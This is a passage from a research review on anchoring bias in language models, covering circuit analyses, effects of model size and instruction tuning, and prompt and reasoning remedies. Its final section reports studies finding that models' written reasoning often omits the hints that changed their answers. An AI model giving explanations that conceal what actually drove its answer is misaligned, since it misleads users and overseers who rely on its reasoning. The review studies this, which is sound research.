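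The location of the effect depended on the model family. The important connections started in the middle and later layers in Qwen but earlier in Llama. In Llama, their importance dropped sharply after the midpoint. Huang and colleagues found a shallow effect in the same tuned Llama model, so their result may not apply to other families.

### Do the circuits transfer?

Within each model, the circuits for high and low anchors were closely related, sharing about two-thirds of their top 5 percent of connections. Using the high-anchor circuit for low anchors, or the reverse, gave average scores of 0.93 to 0.98, nearly the same as using the matching circuit.

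One reason for the shared connections is that the task is almost identical whether the slot machine shows 15 or 49. The model has to read the number, relate it to the list of options and compare the anchor's option with the correct one. None of these steps requires separate components for raising and lowering an estimate. Some of the shared connections may also respond to any number that replaces the Xs, or carry information about the correct answer, which is part of the logit difference in both cases. Adding a slot-machine number that isn't among the options would help distinguish these possibilities.

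Circuits transferred less reliably between base and tuned models. This was especially true of small circuits for low anchors. The table shows the share of the gap recovered by the top 5 percent of connections. Values above 1 mean the circuit overshot the control result.

| Model and anchor | Its own circuit | Circuit for the opposite anchor | Circuit from the other version of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
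| Base Qwen, low | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Tuned Qwen, low | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
| Base Llama, low | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Tuned Llama, low | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Base Qwen, high | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Tuned Qwen, high | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Base Llama, high | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Tuned Llama, high | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

The base and tuned circuits also shared about 65 percent of their connections, so simple overlap can't explain the difference. Owusu and colleagues suggest that further training keeps the broad layout but changes which connections matter most. A small circuit could then lack a few crucial connections that a larger one would include. Averaged over all circuit sizes, transfer between versions still scored 0.90 to 0.99.

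Some of the variation may be noise. In base Llama, low anchors changed the logit difference by only 0.12, and dividing by such a small gap magnifies any error. The drop from 0.92 to 0.29 in base Qwen is more convincing, because the gap there was about ten times as large. The averages also cap every value at 1, so an overshoot such as 1.86 counts as perfect recovery.

### Copying, evidence or related values?

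The best evidence that models have a copying mechanism comes from research on words. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that models become more likely to produce any token that has appeared in the prompt, even a random one, an effect they call contextual entrainment. In GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, putting an unrelated word such as "Promotion" before a question could make the model 10 to 100 times as likely to answer with that word, though it usually remained a very unlikely answer.

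They also found attention heads responsible for much of the effect. When Llama-3.1-8B answered questions about capital cities, the distracting city ranked about 1,757th among possible next tokens without the extra text and 38th with it. Switching off 36 of the model's 1,024 heads for these questions moved the city back down to about 1,290th and did little harm to the model's other abilities. The meaning of the extra text still mattered, because false statements such as "Japan is in Africa" had a stronger effect than true ones.

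Niu and colleagues found different heads for different kinds of fact, but Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, found considerable overlap. Across 19 kinds of relation in the same model, a shared set of heads counteracted the distraction about as well as sets chosen for each relation. A mechanism this general could plausibly act on numbers too, but neither study tested numerical anchors. Both studies also measured the effect only on the next token, and *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it accumulates over a whole sentence when a model writes freely.

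Simple copying can't fully explain the multiple-choice results. The slot-machine sentence contains "49", but the model has to answer with a letter, and the letter for 49 changes as the researchers rotate the options. Making "49" more probable as the next token would not favor that letter. The model may still be copying in some sense, but it must also match the number in the sentence to the same number in the list.

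None of the three anchoring studies can show whether a model treats the number as evidence, because none compared the same number from a random source and a reliable one. If the same connections carried the number's influence equally strongly in both cases, the model would probably not be taking the source into account. A difference in the connections or their strength would suggest that it was.

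Uncertain models shift more, but that doesn't settle the question either, because weighing evidence and copying would both produce this pattern. Suppose an anchor adds 2 to the logit of its own option. If all nine options start out equally probable, the anchor's option rises from 11 to 48 percent. If the correct option starts at 95 percent and the others share the rest equally, the same boost raises the anchor's option from 0.6 to only 4.4 percent.

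If anchors activate related values, options near the anchor should gain probability too. The logit difference can't show this because it leaves those options out, and the average answer can't distinguish a small gain for many options from a large gain for one. A version of Strack and Mussweiler's test with height and width would also help tell copying apart from an effect based on related facts, since only the latter should weaken when the dimension changes.

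Switching off the entrainment heads during an anchoring task would test copying more directly than anything done so far. If the anchoring effect remained, those heads could not be its main cause.

The present evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and researchers have traced the circuits only for multiple-choice questions, not for models that write their own estimates. The results depend heavily on the question format. Tuned Qwen's answers moved in the expected direction after both anchors on 66 percent of questions with nine options, but on only 2 percent with two options. With two options, a high anchor lowered the average answer by 42 percent of the range. A mechanism that simply favored the repeated number would have raised it, so the model may have been rejecting the slot machine's number as a distraction.

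## Do larger or further-trained models shift less?

Larger models usually shift less on factual questions, probably in large part because they know more of the answers. On decisions with no right answer, such as how to divide a budget, larger models have not consistently shifted less. There is less evidence on further training, and much of it concerns biases other than anchoring.

A newer model often has more parameters than an older one (the values adjusted during training, whose number is the usual measure of size), a different kind of training, and more recent data and methods. In the SynAnchors test, Qwen2.5-0.5B had the highest share of anchored questions and Qwen3-235B the lowest. Qwen3-235B has 470 times as many parameters, but it is also a reasoning model from a later generation, so the gap doesn't show which difference mattered.

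### Three tests of size

In the SynAnchors results of Huang and colleagues, three pairs of instruction-tuned models come from the same developer, and the larger model in each pair had a smaller share of anchored questions. The share fell from 57.1 percent in Llama-3.2-1B to 34.7 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, from 37.0 percent in GPT-4o-mini to 27.3 percent in GPT-4o, and from 60.5 percent in Qwen2.5-0.5B to 40.0 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. The figure for Qwen2.5-0.5B comes almost entirely from slot-machine questions, however.

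Size is not the only influence. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 34.7 to 51.1 percent, a spread of 16 points, compared with a gap of 22 points between the two Llama models. Most of the improvement in the Llama pair was on the slot-machine questions, where the share fell from 67.5 to 29.0 percent. On comparison questions it fell only from 47.7 to 38.3 percent. The slot-machine measure also reflects inconsistency between answers, so the larger model may have improved partly by giving more consistent answers.

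Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models on eight biases. For anchoring, they wrote 40 scenarios and filled in each one in 25 ways, at five levels of detail, for 5,000 prompts. In their example of the bias, a statement that 130,000 people traveled on Florida's interstates last year is followed by the question of how many people live in Florida. An answer in the hundreds of thousands counts as biased, because the true figure is over 20 million. The score is the share of unbiased responses.

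Malberg and colleagues ran the budget test described earlier on 20 models, with 1,000 decisions each. The average anchoring score was 0.39, on a scale from 0 (no anchoring) to 1 (the maximum).

The table shows models from the three tests, with Knipper's scores reversed so that a higher figure always means more anchoring.

| Model | SynAnchors questions anchored | Biased responses in Knipper's scenarios | Score on budget decisions |
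|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 57.1% | 35.7% | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | – | 46.5% | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.7% | 45.8% | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | – | 33.6% | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | – | – | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.5% | 43.7% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 42.0% | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | – | 23.9% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.0% | – | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 27.3% | – | 0.60 |

Llama-3.2-1B is among the most anchored models in the first test, about level with the 70-billion-parameter model in the second, and among the least anchored in the third. The results probably differ because the tests score poor answers differently. Knipper and colleagues don't count an unrelated answer as biased, so a model that often gives unrelated answers can get a good score. On the budget decisions, a model that chose at random would score 0. Llama-3.2-1B failed to choose any option in 33 percent of Malberg's tests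 across all 30 biases, which suggests that it often couldn't do the task. SynAnchors, by contrast, can count erratic answers as a large shift.

The effect of size is clearer when the smallest models are left out. In Knipper's scenarios, the share of biased responses from Qwen2.5 stayed between 42 and 44 percent from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, then fell to 29.7 percent at 14 billion, 27.7 percent at 32 billion and 23.9 percent at 72 billion. Other families were less regular: Falcon3 was more biased at 10 billion parameters than at 3 or 7 billion, and OLMo-2 was slightly more biased at 13 billion than at 7 billion. Knipper and colleagues conclude that the benefit of size levels off after about 32 billion parameters, but this describes the average over all eight biases.

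Larger models had no such advantage on the budget decisions. GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash (0.41 versus 0.29), and Mistral Large slightly higher than Mistral Small (0.40 versus 0.37). In the Gemma 2 family, the larger model scored slightly lower (0.33 at 27 billion parameters versus 0.36 at 9 billion). Across all 30 biases, Malberg and colleagues found no clear correlation between bias and either size or general capability.

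The reversal for GPT-4o is informative because SynAnchors ranks the same two models in the opposite order. A larger model may know roughly how many fjords Norway has, but knowledge doesn't help it find the correct share of an imaginary budget. A more capable model might also be better at treating the suggested percentage as a hint about what the company expects. If so, its higher score would reflect closer attention to the prompt rather than a weaker grasp of the decision.

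Results from more recent models are also mixed. Among the Llama judges that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested, a record of earlier scores shifted ratings substantially at 3 billion parameters but hardly at all at 8 or 70 billion. *AMEL* (2026) tested a related effect without a numerical anchor: how a one-sided conversation history affects later judgments. OpenAI's Nano model shifted toward the history by 0.34 standard deviations, and the larger GPT-5.2 by 0.17. Anthropic's models differed much less (0.22 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.17 for Opus 4.6). In Google's Gemini 2.5, the larger Pro model shifted more than Flash (0.27 versus 0.18), though *AMEL* treats that result as tentative.

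### Does further training remove biases or create them?

Two 2023 studies seem to give opposite answers. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) used 150 problems with a tempting wrong answer and 50 questions with a false premise. In one problem, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the processor costs $40 more than the cooker. The tempting price for the cooker is $160, but the correct one is $80.

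Early models such as GPT-1 mostly gave answers that were neither correct nor tempting. Larger models gave the tempting but wrong answer more often, up to an average of 84.5 percent of the time in the most capable versions of GPT-3. This changed with ChatGPT, which answered 79.5 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 10.5 percent for text-davinci-003, the last of those GPT-3 versions. GPT-4 answered 97 percent correctly.

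OpenAI published few details of either successor, so Hagendorff and Fabi couldn't identify the cause. They also found that text-davinci-003 answered 77.5 percent correctly, nearly matching ChatGPT, when the prompt included 45 solved examples. This suggests that text-davinci-003 already had enough parameters to do much better.

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with versions trained further to follow instructions. One of the three biases it tested was the certainty effect, in which people give up some expected value to avoid risk. Many people prefer a guaranteed $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. When the choice is between a 25 percent chance of $3,000 and a 20 percent chance of $4,000, they tend to choose the chance of $4,000.

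The score is the change in how often a model chooses the $3,000 when that amount becomes certain. It rose from 0.03 in base Mistral-7B to 0.29 in the tuned version, and from 0.00 in GPT-3 to 0.67 in text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. Most of the other scores rose as well, and Itzhak and colleagues conclude that further training can create biases or amplify existing ones.

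However, a base model can score near zero because it isn't responding to the choice at all. In a related test with three products, base GPT-3 nearly always picked the last option, whichever product it was. The researchers also inferred the base models' choices from probabilities but read the tuned models' choices from their written answers. Size had no consistent effect here either. The 11-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5 had higher bias than the 3-billion-parameter version on three measures and lower bias on two.

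The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found strong biases in text-davinci-003. GPT-4 solved nearly all of Hagendorff and Fabi's problems but still showed significant bias on four of Itzhak's five measures, including a score of 0.38 on one version of the product test. Further training had nearly eliminated one kind of error on problems with a checkable answer, but it had not made the model's choices consistent in general. Neither study tested anchoring, so they show only that training can increase or reduce a bias.

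A follow-up, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), did include anchoring, as one of 32 biases. The researchers trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. The resulting models' bias profiles were more similar among models with the same base than among models trained on the same instruction data. On a measure of how well a grouping fits, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028.

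Both scores are low, so the groups overlapped a good deal. The base models also differ in design, size and original training data, although the same pattern appeared in tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which are more alike. The comparison is between whole profiles, so it doesn't show whether anchoring in particular comes from the base model. Some bias scores changed considerably when the researchers repeated the same training with a different random seed, so a difference in anchoring between one base model and one tuned version could be partly due to chance.

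### Certain models resist, even when they are wrong

Owusu and Feldman provide the most direct evidence on anchoring and training. They tested six models: the base, instruction-tuned and distilled versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and three similar Qwen models with 7 billion parameters. They asked each model 50 questions, with two slot-machine numbers per question, and so had 600 measurements of how much probability moved between the candidate answers.

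They then used regression to estimate how this shift varied with the model's certainty and accuracy before it saw the number. An increase of one standard deviation in certainty was associated with a 0.037 decrease in total variation distance (p = .001), meaning that 3.7 percentage points less probability moved to other answers. Accuracy had no significant effect once the analysis included certainty (p = .48). The main findings were the same with 99 questions.

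Suppose one model gives a 90 percent probability to 78, Gandhi's true age at death, and another gives 90 percent to 70. Based on these results, a number from a slot machine should shift both models' estimates by about the same small amount. If each model gave its top answer only 30 percent, both estimates would shift more, including that of the model whose top answer was correct.

This follows from how models calculate probabilities. As the earlier example with logits showed, a boost to the anchor's option moves little probability when another option already dominates, whether or not that other option is correct. An answer that doesn't shift is therefore poor evidence that the model is right. Asking the same question with several different anchors could reveal answers the model was unsure of, but would miss its confident mistakes.

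Accuracy may still matter despite the nonsignificant result. In separate analyses of the six models, it had a significant effect only in instruction-tuned Qwen, where larger errors apparently went with larger shifts. Certainty here means how sure a model was when choosing among nine listed answers, which may differ from how sure it would sound in conversation.

Owusu and Feldman report that further training strengthens the link between certainty and resistance. When they combined the base models, the link was weak and not significant (−0.012, p = .54). It was significantly stronger in the instruction-tuned models, by 0.072, and in the distilled models, by 0.054. The results for individual models are less uniform. These are the changes in total variation distance for each standard deviation of certainty:

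| Family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.055 | −0.053 | −0.066 |
| Qwen | −0.023 | −0.084 | −0.017 |

Instruction tuning made the link much stronger in Qwen but left it unchanged in Llama. Owusu and Feldman suggest that the combined result for base models looks weak because the two models' certainty is on different scales. The distilled Qwen model also comes from a version specialized in mathematics, so it differs from the other two in more than distillation. The clearest evidence for a stronger link after instruction tuning therefore comes from a single pair of models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen.

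A stronger link between certainty and the size of the shift also doesn't mean that a model shifts less overall. A base model might move 15 percent of its probability on every question, while its tuned version moves 5 percent when it is certain and 35 percent when it is uncertain. Certainty would better predict the tuned model's shifts, but whether that model shifted less overall would depend on how many questions it was certain about.

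High anchors had more effect than low ones in all six models, and the difference was significant in four. It was largest in instruction-tuned Qwen, where high anchors moved about 13 percentage points more probability than low ones. The difference was generally largest at medium certainty, though in this model it persisted on questions where certainty was above 80 percent. The bare-question control may account for part of the difference.

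The low anchors consistently pulled down the base models' answers, but they changed the instruction-tuned models' answers without a consistent downward pull. Distilled Llama moved toward the low anchor as consistently as its base version, on 92 percent of questions, while distilled Qwen did so on 74 percent.

### Questions that memory can't answer

A large model could look immune to anchoring because it knows more facts and is therefore certain of more answers. When a model already puts nearly all its probability on one answer, an anchor shifts its estimate little. On a test of familiar facts, the anchoring index would then fall with model size even if large and small models treated irrelevant numbers in the same way.

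*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* found a contrast between familiar facts and invented quantities that shows how large this effect can be. It tested gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion parameters. For invented quantities, the model had nothing to remember, and its size gave it almost no protection from the anchor, although the anchor was also the only evidence in the prompt. The exceptions were 3 to 4 percent of those questions, on which the anchor was implausibly small and the model gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher.

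Newer models still show anchoring on budget decisions, where there is also no answer to look up. Kraishan put five of Malberg's anchoring questions to seven models, all released in 2025 or later, and the average shift was toward the anchor in every model. On four of the other five biases in that study, the models leaned the opposite way from people, so anchoring has been unusually persistent.

SynAnchors is better evidence that size helps, because the annotators chose questions that common models couldn't answer. But a model that hasn't learned the average weight of a pelican, for example, may still know that a large bird weighs roughly 5 to 15 kg, which is enough to reject the slot machine's 114. Larger models probably have more of this partial knowledge. This advantage is useful, but it would shrink on more obscure subjects.

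A model would be more impressive if it had no idea of the answer and still ignored a number because the prompt called it random. Jhang's experiment offers hints of this. Random numbers barely moved Claude Sonnet 5.5 or gpt-oss-120b, while Qwen3-8B nearly repeated them. But these models come from different developers and differ in training as well as size, and the larger ones may have known more about the answers.

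### Comparisons within one family

A fair test of size would use one generation of models with the same kind of training. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models would suit this because they range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Knipper's results suggest that something changes between 7 and 14 billion. Researchers could first measure each model's certainty without an anchor, then compare the models on questions where they were equally uncertain, such as those where each model's most likely answer had a probability of 20 to 30 percent. If the 72-billion-parameter model still shifted less than the 7-billion one, greater certainty could not explain the difference.

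Researchers could also measure what Jhang calls source selectivity, which is the anchoring index for a number from a reliable source minus the index for the same number from a random generator. A large model with an index of 0.05 for both has a selectivity of zero, perhaps because it can answer the questions without the number. A model with indexes of 0.80 and 0.05 has a selectivity of 0.75, because it uses the number when the source is reliable and ignores it otherwise. If selectivity rose with size on questions that none of the models could answer, that would be good evidence that larger models are better at judging relevance.

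To isolate the role of instruction tuning, researchers need to compare base and tuned versions of the same model, scored in the same way. Owusu and colleagues ran matched pairs of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions, but mainly to find the connections that carry the effect. Repeating the instruction tuning with several random seeds would show whether a difference was larger than chance variation. Testing both versions at every size would also help, because a single pair at 7 billion parameters may not represent the others. In Ren and Wang's experiments on repeated words, the effect in sentence completion grew with size in base Qwen models and shrank in tuned ones.

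Release date is the hardest of the three to isolate, because a newer model nearly always has different training too. One of the closest pairs is Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, which have the same number of parameters. In Knipper's scenarios, 33.6 percent of the older model's responses were biased, compared with 35.0 percent of the newer model's, so at least in this family, the later release was no less biased.

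## Does reasoning before the answer, or an instruction, reduce the shift?

Reasoning before answering may reduce anchoring on some factual questions, but little evidence suggests it does so for forecasts, budgets or ratings. Telling a model to ignore the anchor has also had mixed results.

### Fast and slow thinking

Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic judgment from slow, deliberate reasoning. On this view, an anchor affects fast judgment, and slow reasoning can correct its effect. Huang et al. and Kraishan both apply this idea to language models, treating the chain of thought as slow reasoning. If the comparison holds, a model's answers should shift less when it reasons for longer.

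Reasoning before the answer may not reduce the shift. Röseler's group hurried people and found no increase in anchoring, so the idea that more thinking reduces anchoring has little support even in humans. A language model also, in effect, processes the whole prompt again for every token of its reasoning, so the anchor is still there, and the reasoning may repeat it or build on it.

The best evidence for the prediction comes from the SynAnchors test, where the two reasoning models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, had the lowest shares of anchored questions. But the share for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first, was nearly as low. Of the 60 comparison questions, Qwen3-235B was anchored on 20, DeepSeek-R1 on 19 and GPT-4o on 22. Huang and colleagues collected only 30 answers per comparison question from Qwen3-235B, instead of 100, which made it harder for a shift to count as significant. They didn't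 test either reasoning model with its reasoning turned off, so other differences between the models could explain the gap.

### Remedies on the SynAnchors questions

The same team tried several remedies on two models that don't normally reason before answering. The table shows the share of all questions that still counted as anchored.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
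| Told to think cautiously | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Given a background fact | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Asked to rethink its answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Trained on unanchored answers | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| DoLa, low layers | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| DoLa, high layers | 38.5% | 38.0% |
| Told to set its own criteria first | 24.7% | 40.8% |

DoLa changes how the model picks each token by comparing the predictions of an early layer with those of the last one. Neither version made much difference. The background facts may have done harm because they could contain other numbers. For example, the fact added to a question about plastic packaging waste was that the UK has about 27.8 million households.

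The effect of training is probably larger than the small improvement measured. Huang and colleagues retested only the questions not used in training and kept the original results for the rest, so part of the total could not change.

The most successful remedy, Anti-DP, is a follow-up question about how the model would judge the quantity without a reference value. The model writes up to 128 tokens of reasoning and then answers again. The number of anchored comparison questions fell from 23 of 60 to 11 of 58 in Llama, and from 26 of 60 to 20 of 58 in Qwen. The extra turn alone is unlikely to explain this, because asking for a more accurate answer helped Llama on only one comparison question and made Qwen worse.

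On the slot-machine questions, however, Anti-DP raised the share of anchored questions from 29 to 33 percent in Llama and from 35 to 50 percent in Qwen. Free reasoning may have made the answers more variable, which also raises the score for these questions. Still, these results provide no evidence that reasoning helps a model ignore an openly irrelevant number.

### Hints from experts

Lou and Sun tested four remedies in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, and none worked. Their questions came from Play the Future, a game in which people predict events such as tomorrow's weather or next week's share price. Each prompt contained a relevant fact, and most also contained a high or a low hint. Lou and Sun tested the remedies on 12 questions where the hint was another player's prediction, which they treated as an expert opinion. Each model answered each version of a question 30 times.

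The models were told to reason step by step, to work out general principles first, to ignore the hint, or to reflect on their answer and correct it. These are the average anchoring indexes over the 12 questions, based on mean answers:

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Reason step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ignore the hint | 0.89 | 0.88 |
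| Reflect and correct | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The models gave answers close to the prediction they were shown. Relying on an expert's prediction could be reasonable, but it is harder to defend when the user has asked the model to ignore it. The instruction may have been less effective because it called the prediction "an answer from a PTF expert", which drew attention to its authority.

Showing GPT-4 both predictions at once worked better. On eight of the 12 questions, its answer was then close to the one it gave with no prediction. In one question, the temperature in Ottawa had been 68°F the previous Sunday, and two players predicted 60°F and 76°F for the next Sunday. GPT-4 answered 68°F with no prediction, about 61°F or 76°F when it saw one prediction and reasoned step by step, and 68.5°F when it saw both.

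The two predictions may have cancelled out, since 68 is halfway between them. The other four questions support this explanation. Lou and Sun note that the method worked when the hints fell on either side of the original answer. On one of the remaining questions, either prediction alone raised GPT-4's answer, from 234,700 to 381,525 or 522,600. Given both, it answered about 453,500, almost exactly halfway between the two anchored answers and far above the original. Collecting several opinions helps only if some are too high and others too low.

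### Tokens allowed and tokens used

Kraishan tested the prediction most directly, by varying how much the same models reasoned. The study used 30 short management scenarios from the collection by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases. Each scenario had a control version and a version with the biasing detail. Seven models from four families answered each version ten times per setting, for 12,350 calls in total.

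The reasoning models ran with limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens. A limit is only a request, and the models did not all follow it, so Kraishan recorded how many reasoning tokens each call used. These are the averages:

| Token limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
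| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

The limit set on reasoning tokens can differ from the amount of reasoning a model does. GPT-5.1 used about the same number of tokens at all three positive limits, because the service that passed on the requests converted each limit into the same effort setting. Someone who compared only the limits might conclude that eight times as much reasoning had no effect on GPT-5.1, when the amount of reasoning had hardly changed. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even with a limit of zero, so Kraishan excluded those 1,300 calls and used related models without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Instruct, for comparison.

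Anchoring moved the answers by an average of 0.163 of the scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.111 to 0.215), or about 1.6 options on an 11-point scale. Model averages ranged from 0.11 in the thinking version of Qwen3 to 0.20 in Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking. Anchoring did not reliably fall as the models used more reasoning tokens, and neither did any of the other five biases.

Kraishan also compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts. In all four families, the biasing details shifted the reasoning model slightly more, by an average of 0.031 of the scale, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .157).

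This comparison pools all six biases, so it could hide a benefit for anchoring. If reasoning halved the anchoring effect from 0.16 to 0.08 but increased each of the other five shifts by 0.016, the average would stay the same. Among the models, a reasoning model had the smallest anchoring effect and a model without reasoning had the largest, which is compatible with some benefit.

The separate test for anchoring avoids the pooling but has only five questions, too few to rule out a modest decline. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 used substantially more tokens when the limit was higher, and no model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens for any combination of question and setting. So the results don't show what would happen if a model reasoned for tens of thousands of tokens.

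### Restating the numbers

For the anchoring questions, Kraishan added a version that told the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This lowered the anchoring score by 0.015, about a tenth of the original effect. On an 11-point scale, that would move the average answer back by about 0.15 points.

The score fell on all five questions, by 0.004 to 0.036, and in five of the seven models. The result was not quite significant (p = .057). A simple count of how many questions improved could not have reached significance either, because with only five questions, even five out of five has a two-sided probability of .063 by chance.

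Kraishan points out that adding one line to the prompt reduced the shift, while more reasoning did not. The evidence for that contrast is weak, because neither result was significant and the reduction was small. The study also had no neutral instruction for comparison, such as asking the model to restate the names in the prompt, so any extra task before the answer might have had the same effect.

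### Warnings to a model judge

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two instructions on GPT-4.1 as a judge. One was to analyze each criterion step by step before scoring, and the other was to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision details. The judge scored a single summary from 0 to 5, either with no history or with a record of a failed attempt. The last column shows how much the new score rose for each extra point in the prior score.

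| Instruction | No history | With prior score | Change | Rise per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

Step-by-step analysis made the judge more dependent on the prior score. After the warning, the value of the prior score no longer affected the rating, but the presence of a score still lowered it by almost half a point. The warning therefore seems to have stopped the judge from anchoring on the number but left it generally stricter toward a text that had failed before. With only one of these two measures, a researcher would have judged the warning either a complete success or a complete failure.

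The warning did better when GPT-4.1 had to label messages as compliant, drifting or prohibited. Over all 441 messages, adding a wrong label to the prompt lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points with the standard prompt, 10 with step-by-step analysis and 4 with the warning. Step-by-step analysis did not reduce the effect of the wrong label, though it raised accuracy slightly, from 49 to 52 percent, when the prompt had no label.

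A model told to disregard information can also overcorrect for it. Jhang told models how a situation had turned out, then asked them to set this aside and estimate how likely the outcome had seemed beforehand. Four model configurations gave lower estimates than they had given without knowing the outcome. In Claude Sonnet 5.5, this instruction lowered the estimates by 3.93 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash overshot by 1.94 points at a low reasoning setting and by 3.97 at a high one. The study tested hindsight rather than anchoring.

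Other changes to the prompt have also had mixed effects. Asking for five estimates reduced anchoring in one model and increased it in another. Assigning a personality changed the effect of earlier documents in ways that differed between models.

### Is there anything to recover?

Reasoning may help when it lets the model recall a fact or complete a calculation, which could explain the mixed results. A model that knows roughly how much a pelican weighs can reject a slot machine's 114 as an estimate. A model asked what share of a budget to spend on a project has no comparable fact to recall. The suggested 87 percent may be the only figure it has, and more reasoning may just produce more arguments for an answer near it.

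No experiment has tested this hypothesis directly. It fits the finding that reasoning did not reduce anchoring in Kraishan's budget decisions, the judge's rating or Lou and Sun's forecasts. Reasoning does help with calculation. In one of Jhang's experiments without anchors, models that worked through the arithmetic step by step had average errors of at most 0.76 percentage points.

Position bias shows a similar pattern. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured how much an option's position affected economic choices, which have no right answer. With a chain of thought, the estimated effect rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2 9B. It also rose in Ministral 3 8B and changed direction in Qwen 3 8B, from 0.31 to −1.14. Reasoning also generally made the choices more consistent, so part of the increase may reflect less randomness rather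 than a stronger preference for a position.

Some results fit less well. The slot-machine questions in SynAnchors all have factual answers, yet Anti-DP didn't help with them. In Takenami and colleagues' price negotiations, a high opening price affected the reasoning model QwQ less than it affected its base model, though a buyer with a target price can calculate from that target.

Reasoning might also reduce the shift by making a model more certain of its answer, whether or not the answer is right. Owusu and Feldman found that models that were certain of their answers resisted anchors equally well when they were wrong. For example, a model that recalls the wrong starting point for a river may work out a length of 2,000 km and then ignore an anchor of 900 km, even if the true length is 1,000 km. A smaller shift would therefore not be evidence that the reasoning had recovered a fact.

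Researchers could test the hypothesis with a model whose reasoning can be turned on and off, such as GPT-5.1. They would give it the same irrelevant anchors with two sets of questions, one with answers it can work out from what it knows and one asking for budgets or ratings. They should choose questions so that the model is about equally certain of its answers to both sets when it has no anchor and doesn't reason. If the hypothesis is right, turning on reasoning should reduce the shift much more for the questions with answers it can work out.

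### Does the written reasoning mention the anchor?

If a chain of thought were faithful, meaning that it reflected what actually led to the answer, a user could look in it for the anchor and discount the result. Kraishan cites a 2023 study by Turpin, Michael and colleagues in which models gave plausible explanations that never mentioned the cues that had driven their answers. Those models predate today's reasoning models, but Chen, Benton and colleagues found a similar problem in the newer models in 2025. When a hint changed an answer, the models mentioned it less than half the time.

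Reasoning models seem to disclose more of what influences their answers than other models do. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning, but the comparison tested only hints that invited the model to agree with the user. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found that reasoning models were more faithful, but they still had systematic biases that didn't appear in their stated reasoning, even with ordinary prompts.

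Checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint is an imperfect test of faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. In its experiments, a prompt might say that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer. That opinion could lead a model to consider reasons for the answer, and the model could then report those reasons accurately without mentioning the professor. A model can also mention a hint that had no influence on its answer.

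Most of this research uses hints in multiple-choice questions rather than numerical anchors. Huang and colleagues provide some direct evidence on anchors. They used a model to check whether the anchor appeared in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and found that it appeared less often on questions where it had little effect. They take this as a sign that other information in the reasoning dilutes the anchor.

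It is just as plausible that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the number because it was already using it. That would also explain why mentioning the anchor went with more anchoring in this study, while being told to restate it went with slightly less in Kraishan's. A model told to repeat a number will do so whether or not the number influences its answer, so only an unprompted mention could be a sign of influence.

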